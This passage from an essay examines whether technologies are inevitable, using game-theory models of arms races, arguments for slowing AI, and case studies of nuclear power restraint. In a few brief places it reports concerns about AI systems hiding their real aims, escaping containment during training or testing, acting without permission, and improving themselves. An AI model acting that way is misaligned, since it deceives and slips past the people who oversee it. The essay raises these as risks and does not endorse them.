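China came under similar Western pressure, and the economists Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng set out to explain why it gradually disintegrated while Japan rapidly unified and modernised. So outside pressure doesn't guarantee that a society will adopt what it needs. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory, in which societies that fail to adapt lose out to those that do. But if both modernisation and collapse count as confirmation, the theory is hard to refute. The best evidence against it would be a society that went without an important technology for a long time and came to no harm, despite strong neighbouring rivals that had it.

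Japan also fits poorly with the strong form of the early-adopter claim. It began industrialising long after Britain, yet it defeated Russia in 1905 and was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia by the 1940s. The threat forced Japan to adopt, but starting late didn't leave it permanently behind.

Dafoe's other example comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. Britain kept small power stations under local control, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy. As Dafoe tells it, this lasted until the Second World War, when the extra cost became too high and Britain moved towards a national grid. The dates don't quite fit, because in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the grid, and the grid was running before the war began. The case is therefore better evidence for pressure from costs than from that war.

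### Where the pressure is weaker

The theory works best over long periods, among rivals that can reach each other and take each other's resources. Wiblin asked whether it still describes a country like Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and surely doesn't base its housing policy on fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks it still matters because the claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary can push its government into reforms it would otherwise avoid.

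The pressure also depends on how quickly a technology brings benefits. Theories of military innovation mostly deal with fairly narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, look instead at general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses across most of the economy and need many complementary changes. They argue that these technologies affect military strength broadly but late, and partly through gains in civilian productivity. A state may therefore lose little by waiting a few years, and may gain little from adopting early until its industries have changed too.

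Maas accepts that competition has played a large role in the history of technology, but warns of survivorship bias. We mostly know about the societies that won, so whatever they had looks like the reason they won. Some states with complex technology were more exposed to ecological shocks because they relied on long supply chains. Peoples without central bureaucracies often prospered beside empires, and some outlasted them.

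Competition doesn't always reward the more dangerous version of a technology, though Vinge expected it to. Dafoe points out that today's AI assistants sell only if they behave safely and do what users want, so developers have a commercial reason to work on both. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe guesses that without them the market might have produced the method perhaps two years later. But he doubts that customers will pay in advance for protection against problems that today's products don't have, such as a future system hiding its real aims.

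### A game between two rivals

Whether rivalry forces anyone to adopt depends on the payoffs. Suppose two hostile states can each adopt a new weapon or wait. If both wait, each gets 0. If only one adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets −4, because the adopter can bully its rival. If both adopt, each gets −1, because both have paid for the weapon and neither has an edge.

Like the two firms that could each buy a new machine, each state does better by adopting, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, adopting brings 4 instead of 0. If the rival adopts, adopting brings −1 instead of −4. So both adopt and get −1, although each would get 0 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

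Now suppose the weapon is also dangerous to everyone, so that if either state adopts it, both suffer a further harm of 6. A lone adopter gets 4 − 6 = −2 and its rival gets −4 − 6 = −10. If both adopt, each gets −1 − 6 = −7. A state should now wait if it expects its rival to wait, since 0 is better than −2, but it should still adopt if it expects its rival to adopt, since −7 is better than −10. This is an assurance game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

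We can also calculate how confident a state must be that its rival will wait. If the rival adopts with probability *p*, waiting is worth −10*p* on average, while adopting is worth −2(1 − *p*) − 7*p*, or −2 − 5*p*. Waiting is therefore better as long as *p* is below 0.4. If the harm were 12, that threshold would rise to about 0.73. If the harm were less than 4, the state should always adopt, because the gain from adopting alone would outweigh the harm.

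| | Both wait | One adopts alone | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared harm | 0 each | Adopter 4, rival −4 | −1 each |
| Harm of 6 to both if anyone adopts | 0 each | Adopter −2, rival −10 | −7 each |
| Harm of 6 to both from each adopter | 0 each | Adopter −2, rival −10 | −13 each |

The last row drops the assurance game's assumption that a second adopter does no further damage. Under that assumption, a state whose rival has already adopted may as well adopt too. But two states with a dangerous weapon may cause twice as many accidents as one. If each adopter inflicts a harm of 6 on both sides, a state whose rival has adopted gets −10 by waiting and −13 by adopting. Waiting is then best whatever the rival does. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are therefore assuming that a second builder adds little to the danger.

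In practice no government knows the true payoffs, so each acts on what it believes about the harm and about its rival. Suppose the harm is really 6, and one state estimates this correctly, but the other thinks it is only 2. The second state expects to gain by adopting, whether or not its rival does. The first state expects this, so it adopts too, and both end up with −7. The first state can't prevent this by promising to wait, because the second would adopt anyway, so it has to convince the second that the harm is larger. If both already believe the harm is 6, the problem is trust, and it can help if each side has ways to verify that the other is keeping an agreement.

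Rivals can easily underestimate a shared harm that comes from their systems interacting. Dafoe cites the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs that made sense on their own together set off a sudden wave of selling. A firm that had tested only its own program would have had no warning. Exchanges could stop trading and cancel some trades, but rivals with automated weapons might have no such safeguard.

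Whether states can sustain restraint also depends on how long a lead lasts. Suppose the two states play the first game, the one without shared harm, every year, and each waits until the other adopts, then adopts every year after that. A state that adopts first gets 4 in the first year and −1 in every later year, once its rival has responded. By the end of the fifth year it has gained nothing, and after that it is worse off than if it had kept waiting. So a state that cares enough about the future will keep waiting. But if the first adopter's lead were permanent, as the strong form of the early-adopter claim holds, restraint would be much harder to sustain, because the first adopter would collect 4 every year and its rival's threat to respond would not deter it.

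Dafoe thinks coordination could change the outcome. He argues that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of AI to what was safe, even if researchers had solved only 90% of the problem of making systems do what people intend. Without coordination, great powers could come into conflict with each other even if their AI systems obeyed them perfectly.

### Why markets make adoption predictable

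Coordination is harder when there are thousands of rivals, as in many markets. Heilbroner's "economic force field" applies in these markets, where prices guide much of technical change. If a new loom makes cloth more cheaply, we can predict that most mill owners will buy it, even if we know nothing about their characters or politics. In *Technological Determinism Revisited*, the later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner wrote that we can say much more about the path of technical change in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or the Roman empire.

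Peter Perdue, in a reply to Heilbroner, said that premodern farming societies were hardly static. Their slower pace may make it easier to see what a single invention did, because the next one didn't arrive so soon. Also, a predictable choice is not necessarily inevitable. Mill owners respond to prices, and governments can change prices with taxes, subsidies and wage laws. The same theory would then predict that mill owners buy different machines.

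Farming is close to a pure case of market pressure. No single farmer grows enough wheat to affect its price, so each takes the price as given and considers only whether a new method would cut costs. In 1958 the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described what happens when all farmers think this way and called it a treadmill. The Canadian Agri-Food Policy Institute's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) uses his model to explain why farm prices fall over the long run, as supply generally grows more than demand.

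Suppose grain sells for 10 a unit and costs 9 to grow, so every farmer earns 1 a unit. A new method cuts the cost to 7. The first farmers to use it earn 3, because there are too few of them to affect the price. As others follow, total output rises and the price falls to 7.5. Adopters now earn 0.5, and farmers who still use the old method lose 1.5.

| | Price of 10 | Price of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method (cost 9) | Earns 1 | Loses 1.5 |
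| New method (cost 7) | Earns 3 | Earns 0.5 |

At either price, a farmer is better off by 2 a unit with the new method. The incentive to adopt is therefore as strong at the end as at the beginning, but adopting is at first a chance to earn more and later the only way to avoid a loss. Farmers who can't or won't adopt eventually have to leave farming. Those who adopt late stay in business but earn half what they did before the method existed.

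Early adopters do best, though perhaps not for long. A farmer who adopts early enough to sell for one season at the old price earns 3 a unit that season and 0.5 in each later season. After five seasons the total is 5 a unit, the same as if nobody had adopted. From the sixth season on, the early adopter too is worse off than if nobody had adopted. Refusing to adopt wouldn't have prevented this, because the other farmers would have adopted anyway. Most of the lasting benefit goes to buyers, who pay 2.5 less for each unit.

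This result depends on the example's assumptions. If demand grows as fast as supply, the price need not fall. If one region adopts and sells into a huge world market, its farmers can keep their higher profits until other regions catch up. Early adopters may also use those profits to buy land from neighbours who are giving up farming, and would then still have larger farms after the extra profit per unit disappears. The example also assumes that everyone can get the new method, as farmers can get a new seed such as hybrid corn once dealers sell it.

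### What a first mover can keep

A firm that can stop others from copying it may keep its early profits. The business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery explained why in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) and returned to the subject in 1998. They found that, in theory, firms that enter a market first have both advantages and disadvantages.

One advantage of moving first is learning, since in many industries a firm's costs fall as it gains experience. If unit cost drops by 20% each time a firm's total output doubles, a pioneer that has made 8,000 units has doubled its output three more times than a rival that has made 1,000, so its unit cost is about half the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The gap narrows as the rival grows. When the pioneer has made 16,000 units and the rival 8,000, the pioneer's unit cost is 80% of the rival's. The gap can narrow faster if the rival hires the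 pioneer's engineers or buys machines that incorporate what the pioneer learned, though patents and secrecy can slow this spread of knowledge.

A first mover can also acquire scarce assets, such as the best sites, mineral deposits or shelf space in shops. This is profitable only if the firm buys them before others recognise their value, because otherwise the seller will charge more. The first mover also benefits from switching costs. If changing supplier would cost a customer a certain amount in retraining and disruption, a newcomer with an equally good product has to charge at least that much less than the first mover to win that customer.

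Followers, however, can free-ride on the pioneer's spending by copying its research, recruiting workers it trained and selling to customers it taught what the product is for. Later entrants also face less uncertainty. Suppose a new machine comes in two incompatible designs that cost 10 each, and each has an even chance of becoming the standard within a year. A firm that buys now has a 50% chance of having to buy again, so it will pay 15 on average, while a firm that waits a year will pay 10. Buying early is worthwhile only if a year's use of the machine is worth more than 5. Pioneers can also be slow to change when technology or customers' needs shift, because they have invested heavily in the old way of doing things.

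This theory only partly applies to the early-adopter claim, which is mostly about people, firms and states that use a technology rather than sell it. Early users can also gain from learning sooner and from securing scarce staff or supplies. But switching costs, which help a pioneering seller keep its customers, hurt users who chose a system too soon by making it harder to replace.

Lieberman and Montgomery also stressed that firms don't become pioneers at random, since skills, resources and luck all help determine who can enter first. This complicates the many studies that compare pioneers with later entrants.

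## The view that societies can decline or delay a technology

People who think societies can decline or delay a technology can accept that rivalry pushes firms and states to adopt it, but they doubt that this pressure always leads to adoption. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for resisting the pressure in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired*. He wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of atoms, threatened to make humans an endangered species. He didn't think anyone could build adequate shields against these dangers. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant choosing "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous".

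Like the determinists, Joy took technological momentum seriously. He thought the experience of the atomic scientists showed how a process can become hard to stop. Vinge had concluded from this momentum that nobody could stop the work, but Joy saw it as a reason to decide early. He cited limits on nuclear and biological weapons as precedents, though he acknowledged that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because they would require knowledge rather than large facilities or rare materials. Relinquishment is easier to imagine when the dangerous step requires something few people have.

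### Restraint as an ordinary choice

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) addressed people who already feared that AI might kill everyone but had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace accused them of a double standard because they had spent years on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet called it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She used "slowing down" to cover several measures, including cutting funding, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting one type of work until people are confident that it is safe.

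Grace's main historical claim is that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most of the machines we could build are useless, like one that spreads caviar on roads, so nobody builds them. Grace argues that an AI system likely to kill its makers is useless in the same way. She says someone might build it by mistake, but there is no deep economic force behind it.

This argument works only for people who agree about the danger, so Grace also lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed over safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. The list depends on her guesses about value. Researchers at AI Impacts, the group that published her essay, have studied some of these cases more closely.

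Penicillin was delayed even though nobody was trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. If such a valuable drug could go undeveloped for eleven years, economic pressure must be weaker than people assume. The delay also weighs against Mechanize's example of GPT-4, which arrived about two years after it became possible. But because penicillin did arrive, it is evidence only against the claim that technologies come promptly, and not against the weak form of the inevitability claim.

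Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, and to dismiss any delay that can't last forever or any rule that won't stop every dangerous project. She says these are finite quantities that someone has to compare.

### Coordination without a treaty

Grace points out that most coordination happens without the kind of treaty people often picture, which every country signs and then has a reason to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would be bad for them. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would seem odd. A norm can also spread because people fear punishment for breaking it, or for failing to punish others who do.

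The genetic modification of human embryos seems to be a similar case. Grace notes that countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it, despite having no explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. If governments have similar worries, their similar local rules can add up to worldwide restraint.

Norms of this kind work best when countries have little to gain by breaking them. Unlike eating sand, building a powerful AI system might benefit a country greatly if the system turned out to be safe. So Grace also considers what happens when two rivals have a real reason to race.

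In her model, building lowers a side's payoff by 1. If anyone builds, there is a probability *q* of a disaster in which both sides lose 10. If only one side builds and there is no disaster, it takes 10 from its rival. A lone builder therefore expects −1 + 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 9 − 20*q*, so building alone is better than neither side building only if *q* is below 45%. If the rival is going to build anyway, a side that waits loses 10 whether or not the disaster happens. If it builds too, it expects to lose 1 + 10*q*, which is less than 10 as long as *q* is below 90%.

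| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Wait | Build |
| Above 90% | Wait | Wait |

Grace uses a 50% chance of extinction, which makes this an assurance game, and she stresses that the numbers are invented. The 45% threshold assumes that extinction is no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is instead scored at −100 and losing stays at −10, a side should wait if its rival is waiting and the risk exceeds about 8%. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%. That range includes the 8% threshold, so people who agree about almost everything else could disagree about whether they are in an arms race.

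Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. In one setting, the rival works only on capability, and a side that works only on safety can't finish first, but half of its safety work still helps the rival. The best choice in this setting is to work only on safety, because a fairly safe win for the rival is better than an unsafe win of one's own. Grace says the models probably aren't very good, but she uses them to show that the right choice depends on quantities nobody has measured. The fact that a rival is racing therefore isn't enough to prove that one should race too.

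### What a temporary delay is worth

Many people who fear AI think a delay would be too short to matter. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, who predicts that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If he is right, restraint by the leading group would achieve little unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.

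Grace accepts that even huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but she thinks this could be very valuable. Safety research would continue in the meantime. Relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 as the coronavirus spread. One year of delay could therefore help people secure another. This argument is compatible with Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, because it requires only that the technology come later.

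The strongest counterargument is that the delay might come at the wrong time. Safety research may be more productive when researchers can study more advanced systems, so it might be better to go quickly now and slow down near the dangerous point. Holding back research while computing hardware keeps improving could also lead to a sudden jump later, leaving people less time to adapt. Grace thinks these arguments could go either way. She guesses that some efforts to slow AI would be good, and she is surer that people should think about it before ruling it out.

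### Maas's survey of restraint

Grace drew some of her examples from Maas's list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas calls them candidates because many need more research. The causes he finds vary widely and often have little to do with danger.

Some delays happened because nobody saw an opportunity. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries thread quickly across a loom, appeared in 1733. Others involved the law, as when investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. An earlier choice can also draw money and equipment away from an alternative. Maas suggests that early investment in symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades.

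Cancellations have similarly mixed causes. Safety worries and high costs ended plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, while conflicts of interest among French officials helped end the hovertrain project. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Maas also includes governments that restricted firearms or gave up nuclear weapons programmes, cases where the military incentive was much stronger.

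The flying shuttle is good evidence that inventions don't always come when the conditions are ripe, but it isn't evidence of restraint, because nobody decided against it. The same is true of the sawmills, although they do show that a mistaken belief that a law forbids a profitable machine can hold it back. A government deciding whether it can stop a technology will learn more from the smaller number of cases where someone wanted the technology, could probably have built it, and chose not to.

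Maas argues that we undercount restraint because abandoned technologies leave few records, and some decisions to abandon them were secret. People remember a terrible new weapon and the treaty that failed to prevent it, but pay little attention to weapons that were never built. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it was never feasible and that the government would otherwise have raced to complete it.

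Missing records make it look as if governments held back from technologies less often than they did, while counting projects that would never have worked makes it look more often, and nobody knows which error is larger. Suppose governments considered 100 technologies, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the others, they will think that governments held back in 10 cases out of 70, or 14%, rather than 40%. But if 30 of the 40 dropped technologies would never have worked, governments held back from only 10 of the 70 workable ones, which is also 14%.

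### The dispute over early electric cars

One of Maas's examples is the electric car, which had about as large a share of the United States market as the petrol car around 1900. Maas attributes its decline to culture, saying that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring in them. A critic replied that batteries were too weak until lithium-ion cells arrived, and noted that the energy batteries could store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. The critic thought the effect of masculine image on sales was small by comparison and hard to measure.

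A defender of Maas answered that the two explanations are hard to separate. People associated electric cars with women partly because the cars made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand. If buyers had cared more about pollution, manufacturers might have invested more in batteries and improved them sooner.

The critic's argument seems stronger. People who wanted to go touring partly wanted range, which batteries couldn't provide. The defender's point about investment is reasonable, but it needs evidence that chemists at the time could have built much better batteries with more money. Even if Maas is right, customers chose a product they preferred, so the case is weak evidence about whether a society can refuse a technology it wants.

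Maas was cautious about applying his survey to AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long and uncertain programme that produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that had made international weapons bans possible. He concluded that the record of restraint is better than a theory of pure self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time, so restraint deserves study as a backup, though he did not claim that it was desirable yet.

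### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Someone who doubts that people can stop a technology may still hope to influence which technologies come before it. Bostrom proposed this strategy in 2002 and called it differential technological development. It means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. The philosopher Toby Ord later endorsed it in his book *The Precipice*.

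Suppose an engineered virus becomes possible in year 10 and a broad vaccine against it in year 15, leaving the world exposed for five years. If governments delay the virus by three years and bring the vaccine forward by two, both arrive in year 13 and the gap disappears. Because this strategy doesn't permanently stop either technology, it is compatible with the weak form of the inevitability claim, but it conflicts with Mechanize's view that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose.

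It is hard to know in advance which technologies will protect people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI systems better behaved, but it also made them easier to sell. Research on viruses can help both vaccine makers and attackers. A government that tries to speed up defensive technology could therefore increase the danger.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism but do not call for a halt to AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, even if the systems improve quickly.

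Their reasoning rests on the stages between an AI model and its effects on the world, each of which can delay the next. Developers first have to turn the model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly any ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

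Narayanan and Kapoor find these delays hopeful. If AI's benefits and harms come mostly from how people deploy it, employers, regulators and professions have many chances to shape it and can worry less about how fast companies improve their models. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want institutions that can respond to surprises, because they think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument is compatible with laws to address AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

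A believer in competitive selection would reply that institutions can be slow only while they have no faster rivals. Air traffic control is a monopoly, so no competitor can take its business by modernising first. A bank or an army may not have that protection, so the argument probably applies much better to some sectors than to others.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But in *On Inevitability*, written in August 2026, Borretti complains that AI systems "keep escaping containment". A system that can do damage during training or testing can do so before any institution adopts it. The writer Scott Alexander also objects that AI systems might rapidly improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws and organisations. Their answer is persuasive for a hospital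 deciding whether to use AI, but less so for a system acting without permission.

### Whether belief in inevitability makes it come true

If people have more choice than determinists think, believing that they have none could affect what they do. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this may be happening with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across many tasks. People who are sure that AGI is coming feel great pressure to build it first. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

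The assurance game between two states, with its threshold of 40%, shows how this could work. If each state puts the chance that its rival will adopt at 30%, both wait. If each puts it at 50%, both adopt. Either way, the rival does what each state thought it might. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each state does better by adopting whatever its rival does, so persuading both that the technology isn't inevitable wouldn't change their choices.

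Fisher and Severini also explain how a belief can look like independent evidence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the sweeping historical arguments of writers like Vinge and relied on surveys of experts. But in the more recent survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who designed the polls. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer, so the forecasts weren't independent evidence for the belief, though they could still be right.

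Company leaders also help to spread the belief that AI's development is inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic present the decisions of particular firms and investors as the next stage of human history. Altman, for instance, describes a path from the Stone Age to an "Intelligence Age" that is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". But if the path depends on human will, the outcome may not be settled.

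Borretti uses mass unemployment caused by AI to illustrate how the belief that AI is inevitable hides alternatives. Many people propose that the state tax the new economy and pay everyone an income, and then discuss which laws would stop the state from abandoning citizens whose work it no longer needs. Borretti thinks that no law could do this reliably and that the sensible response is therefore to prevent superintelligence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more broadly that treating AI as inevitable narrows the range of policies people consider workable.

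He also asks how something can be inevitable when so few people can do it. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The count is higher if it includes Google or the leading Chinese developers. Having few builders makes it easier for outsiders to stop the work, and means the beliefs of a few executives could matter a great deal.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that belief in AI's inevitability directly affected how senators saw their role. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and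 William Dally of Nvidia used the same image.

The transcripts show that senators held the belief and mentioned it when they discussed a pause, but not that it changed anyone's position. Blumenthal may have judged, perhaps correctly, that Congress would never pass a pause, and he might have opposed one anyway. It is also unclear whether industry witnesses gave senators the idea, since Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third.

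Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns officials or executives to read strong arguments for or against inevitability, then tests whether the two groups make different choices in a realistic exercise with a rival. Company records would also support the theory if they showed that a firm sped up after hearing about a competitor's plans, when neither the technology nor the expected profit had changed. If firms whose leaders doubt that AGI is inevitable invested as heavily as other firms, that would count against the theory.

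Cases where people discover their rival was never racing are especially informative. In late 1944 American investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and fear of a German bomb can't explain why.

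## Have valuable civilian technologies been stopped?

In 2023 AI Impacts published three studies of valuable civilian technologies that people had held back: nuclear power, solar geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote all three, wanted cases where someone could expect a large gain but refrained because of harms that would mostly fall on other people.

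*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' index to these studies, estimates the losses from restraint at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year for nuclear power, $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in total for covid vaccines. These figures are rough and count restraint simply as a loss. People who think the technologies are more dangerous than Heninger does would dispute that.

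Each case also tests the substitutes rule of Barnett and colleagues, which predicts that restraint will fail when a technology has no close substitute and offers a large, quick gain.

### Nuclear power

Italy's abandonment of nuclear power is the clearest case of a country giving up a technology it already had. Italy ran four nuclear plants from the early 1960s. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, it held a referendum on three technical questions, and 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The last two plants closed in 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost Italy more than €50 billion, though the figure came from politicians who wanted to build reactors. The government had begun planning new ones when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011. That June,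 94% of Italian voters rejected the plan.

Italy's restraint is now weakening. On 23 September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but doesn't authorise any reactors, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Cakirtekin (2026), in *Italian lawmakers approve framework law on nuclear energy*, reports that the energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, thinks the first reactors could run in 2034 or 2035. That may be optimistic, because Italy still has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste, and one small reactor of the kind it wants might cost €3–6 billion. Even on the minister's schedule, Italy will have gone at least 44 years without a working nuclear plant.

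World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) quotes Pichetto telling the Senate that Italy "cannot stand idly by and watch developments taking place in other countries". Parliament took almost four decades to accept this argument from competition, and climate targets and Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped persuade it. Italy also never gave up nuclear electricity. It buys a great deal from plants in neighbouring countries, which made it easier to refuse reactors at home.

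Germany took longer to decide. Protests against a planned plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party, and no new reactor began construction after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens chose a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's later government reversed. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation in the Fukushima accident, but the accident set off huge protests in Germany, and Merkel decided to close every plant. Nuclear power had supplied about a fifth of German electricity in 2010. The last reactors shut in April 2023, and their owners are now dismantling them.

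Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of this came from deaths caused by air pollution as fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. AI Impacts relied on this working paper for its figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimated cost to €3–8 billion a year, but the economists concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile.

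The United States never banned reactors, but federal regulators kept adding safety rules, often while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames regulation for most of this, but isn't sure whether regulators had no incentive to keep costs down or opponents of nuclear power wanted construction to be slow and expensive. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged orders in the 1970s. Since 1978, American companies have started and finished only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, although older ones still supply about 20% of the country's electricity.

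AI Impacts estimates what Americans lost by assuming that reactors cost as little to build as in South Korea, about a quarter of the American price. Nuclear electricity might then be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. Moving 20% of the country's supply, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths and $30 billion of climate damage each year. But by 2022 coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity, so this assumes that new reactors would replace every coal plant. If they replaced gas plants instead, they would prevent about 2,000 early deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year, and would directly save almost no money.

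American interest in nuclear power has returned, partly because technology companies want electricity for AI. In 2025 the Trump administration issued several executive orders to speed up reactor construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that delays and cost overruns ended earlier revivals.

France's government, by contrast, adopted a huge nuclear building programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without any parliamentary debate. Nuclear plants now produce about 70% of the country's electricity, and France is planning at least six more large reactors.

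These cases fit the substitutes rule, since coal, gas and imported power replaced nuclear electricity in countries that gave up reactors. But the rule doesn't explain why France and Italy, which both lacked oil, made opposite choices. Whether the cases fit also depends on how the substitutes are compared, because coal is close to nuclear power in price but much worse if the comparison includes a thousand deaths a year.

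### Does limiting a technology keep it expensive?

Costs tend to fall with experience, so a country that limits a technology may also prevent the savings that would have made it more attractive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that this happened to nuclear power. With fewer plants and fewer small experiments, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely.

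The evidence comes mainly from Peter Lang, a researcher at the Australian National University. He uses the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) covers seven countries that together account for 58% of all the power reactors ever built. *Nuclear power learning rates* (Lang 2016) puts the learning rate until about 1970 at 23% in the United States and 27–35% in the other countries except India. The rate then turned negative everywhere except South Korea, reaching −94% in the United States and −82% in Germany.

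At a learning rate of 23%, a reactor that costs 100 would cost about 46 after three doublings of capacity (100 × 0.77³). At a rate of −94%, it would cost about 730 (100 × 1.94³). Lang claims in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017) that if the early trend had continued, nuclear power might now cost a tenth of what it does and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

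This extends a short early trend over half a century, and the early prices are an unreliable starting point. Manufacturers sold some of the first large American reactors at a fixed price and lost money on them, so part of the fall in cost may have been a sales tactic. In 2017 Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler also criticised the international cost data behind such estimates for including early experimental and demonstration reactors and leaving out interest during construction, which is a large expense when a plant takes ten years to build.

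Using Lang's figures to support AI Impacts' claim has a more basic problem. A negative learning rate means that costs rose while capacity was growing. Lang dates the start of the rise to 1967, when utilities were ordering many reactors and the accident at Three Mile Island was still twelve years away, so a shortage of orders can't explain it. Regulation might, as Lang and AI Impacts both think, but the rules would then have raised costs directly, not through a loss of practice.

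France is a useful check because it kept building reactors. Grubler reported in 2010 that French reactors became more expensive as the programme went on, though later figures from the French state auditor suggested a smaller increase. *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls the Flamanville 3 reactor in Normandy "a financial and policy disaster". Flamanville 3 was France's first new reactor in years, so its troubles could reflect lost practice, but lost practice cannot explain the earlier rise in costs.

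A long halt probably did make it harder to build reactors cheaply again, especially in the United States, where suppliers and skilled workers moved to other work. It is less likely that a halt caused the original cost problem, or that nuclear power would now be very cheap without one.

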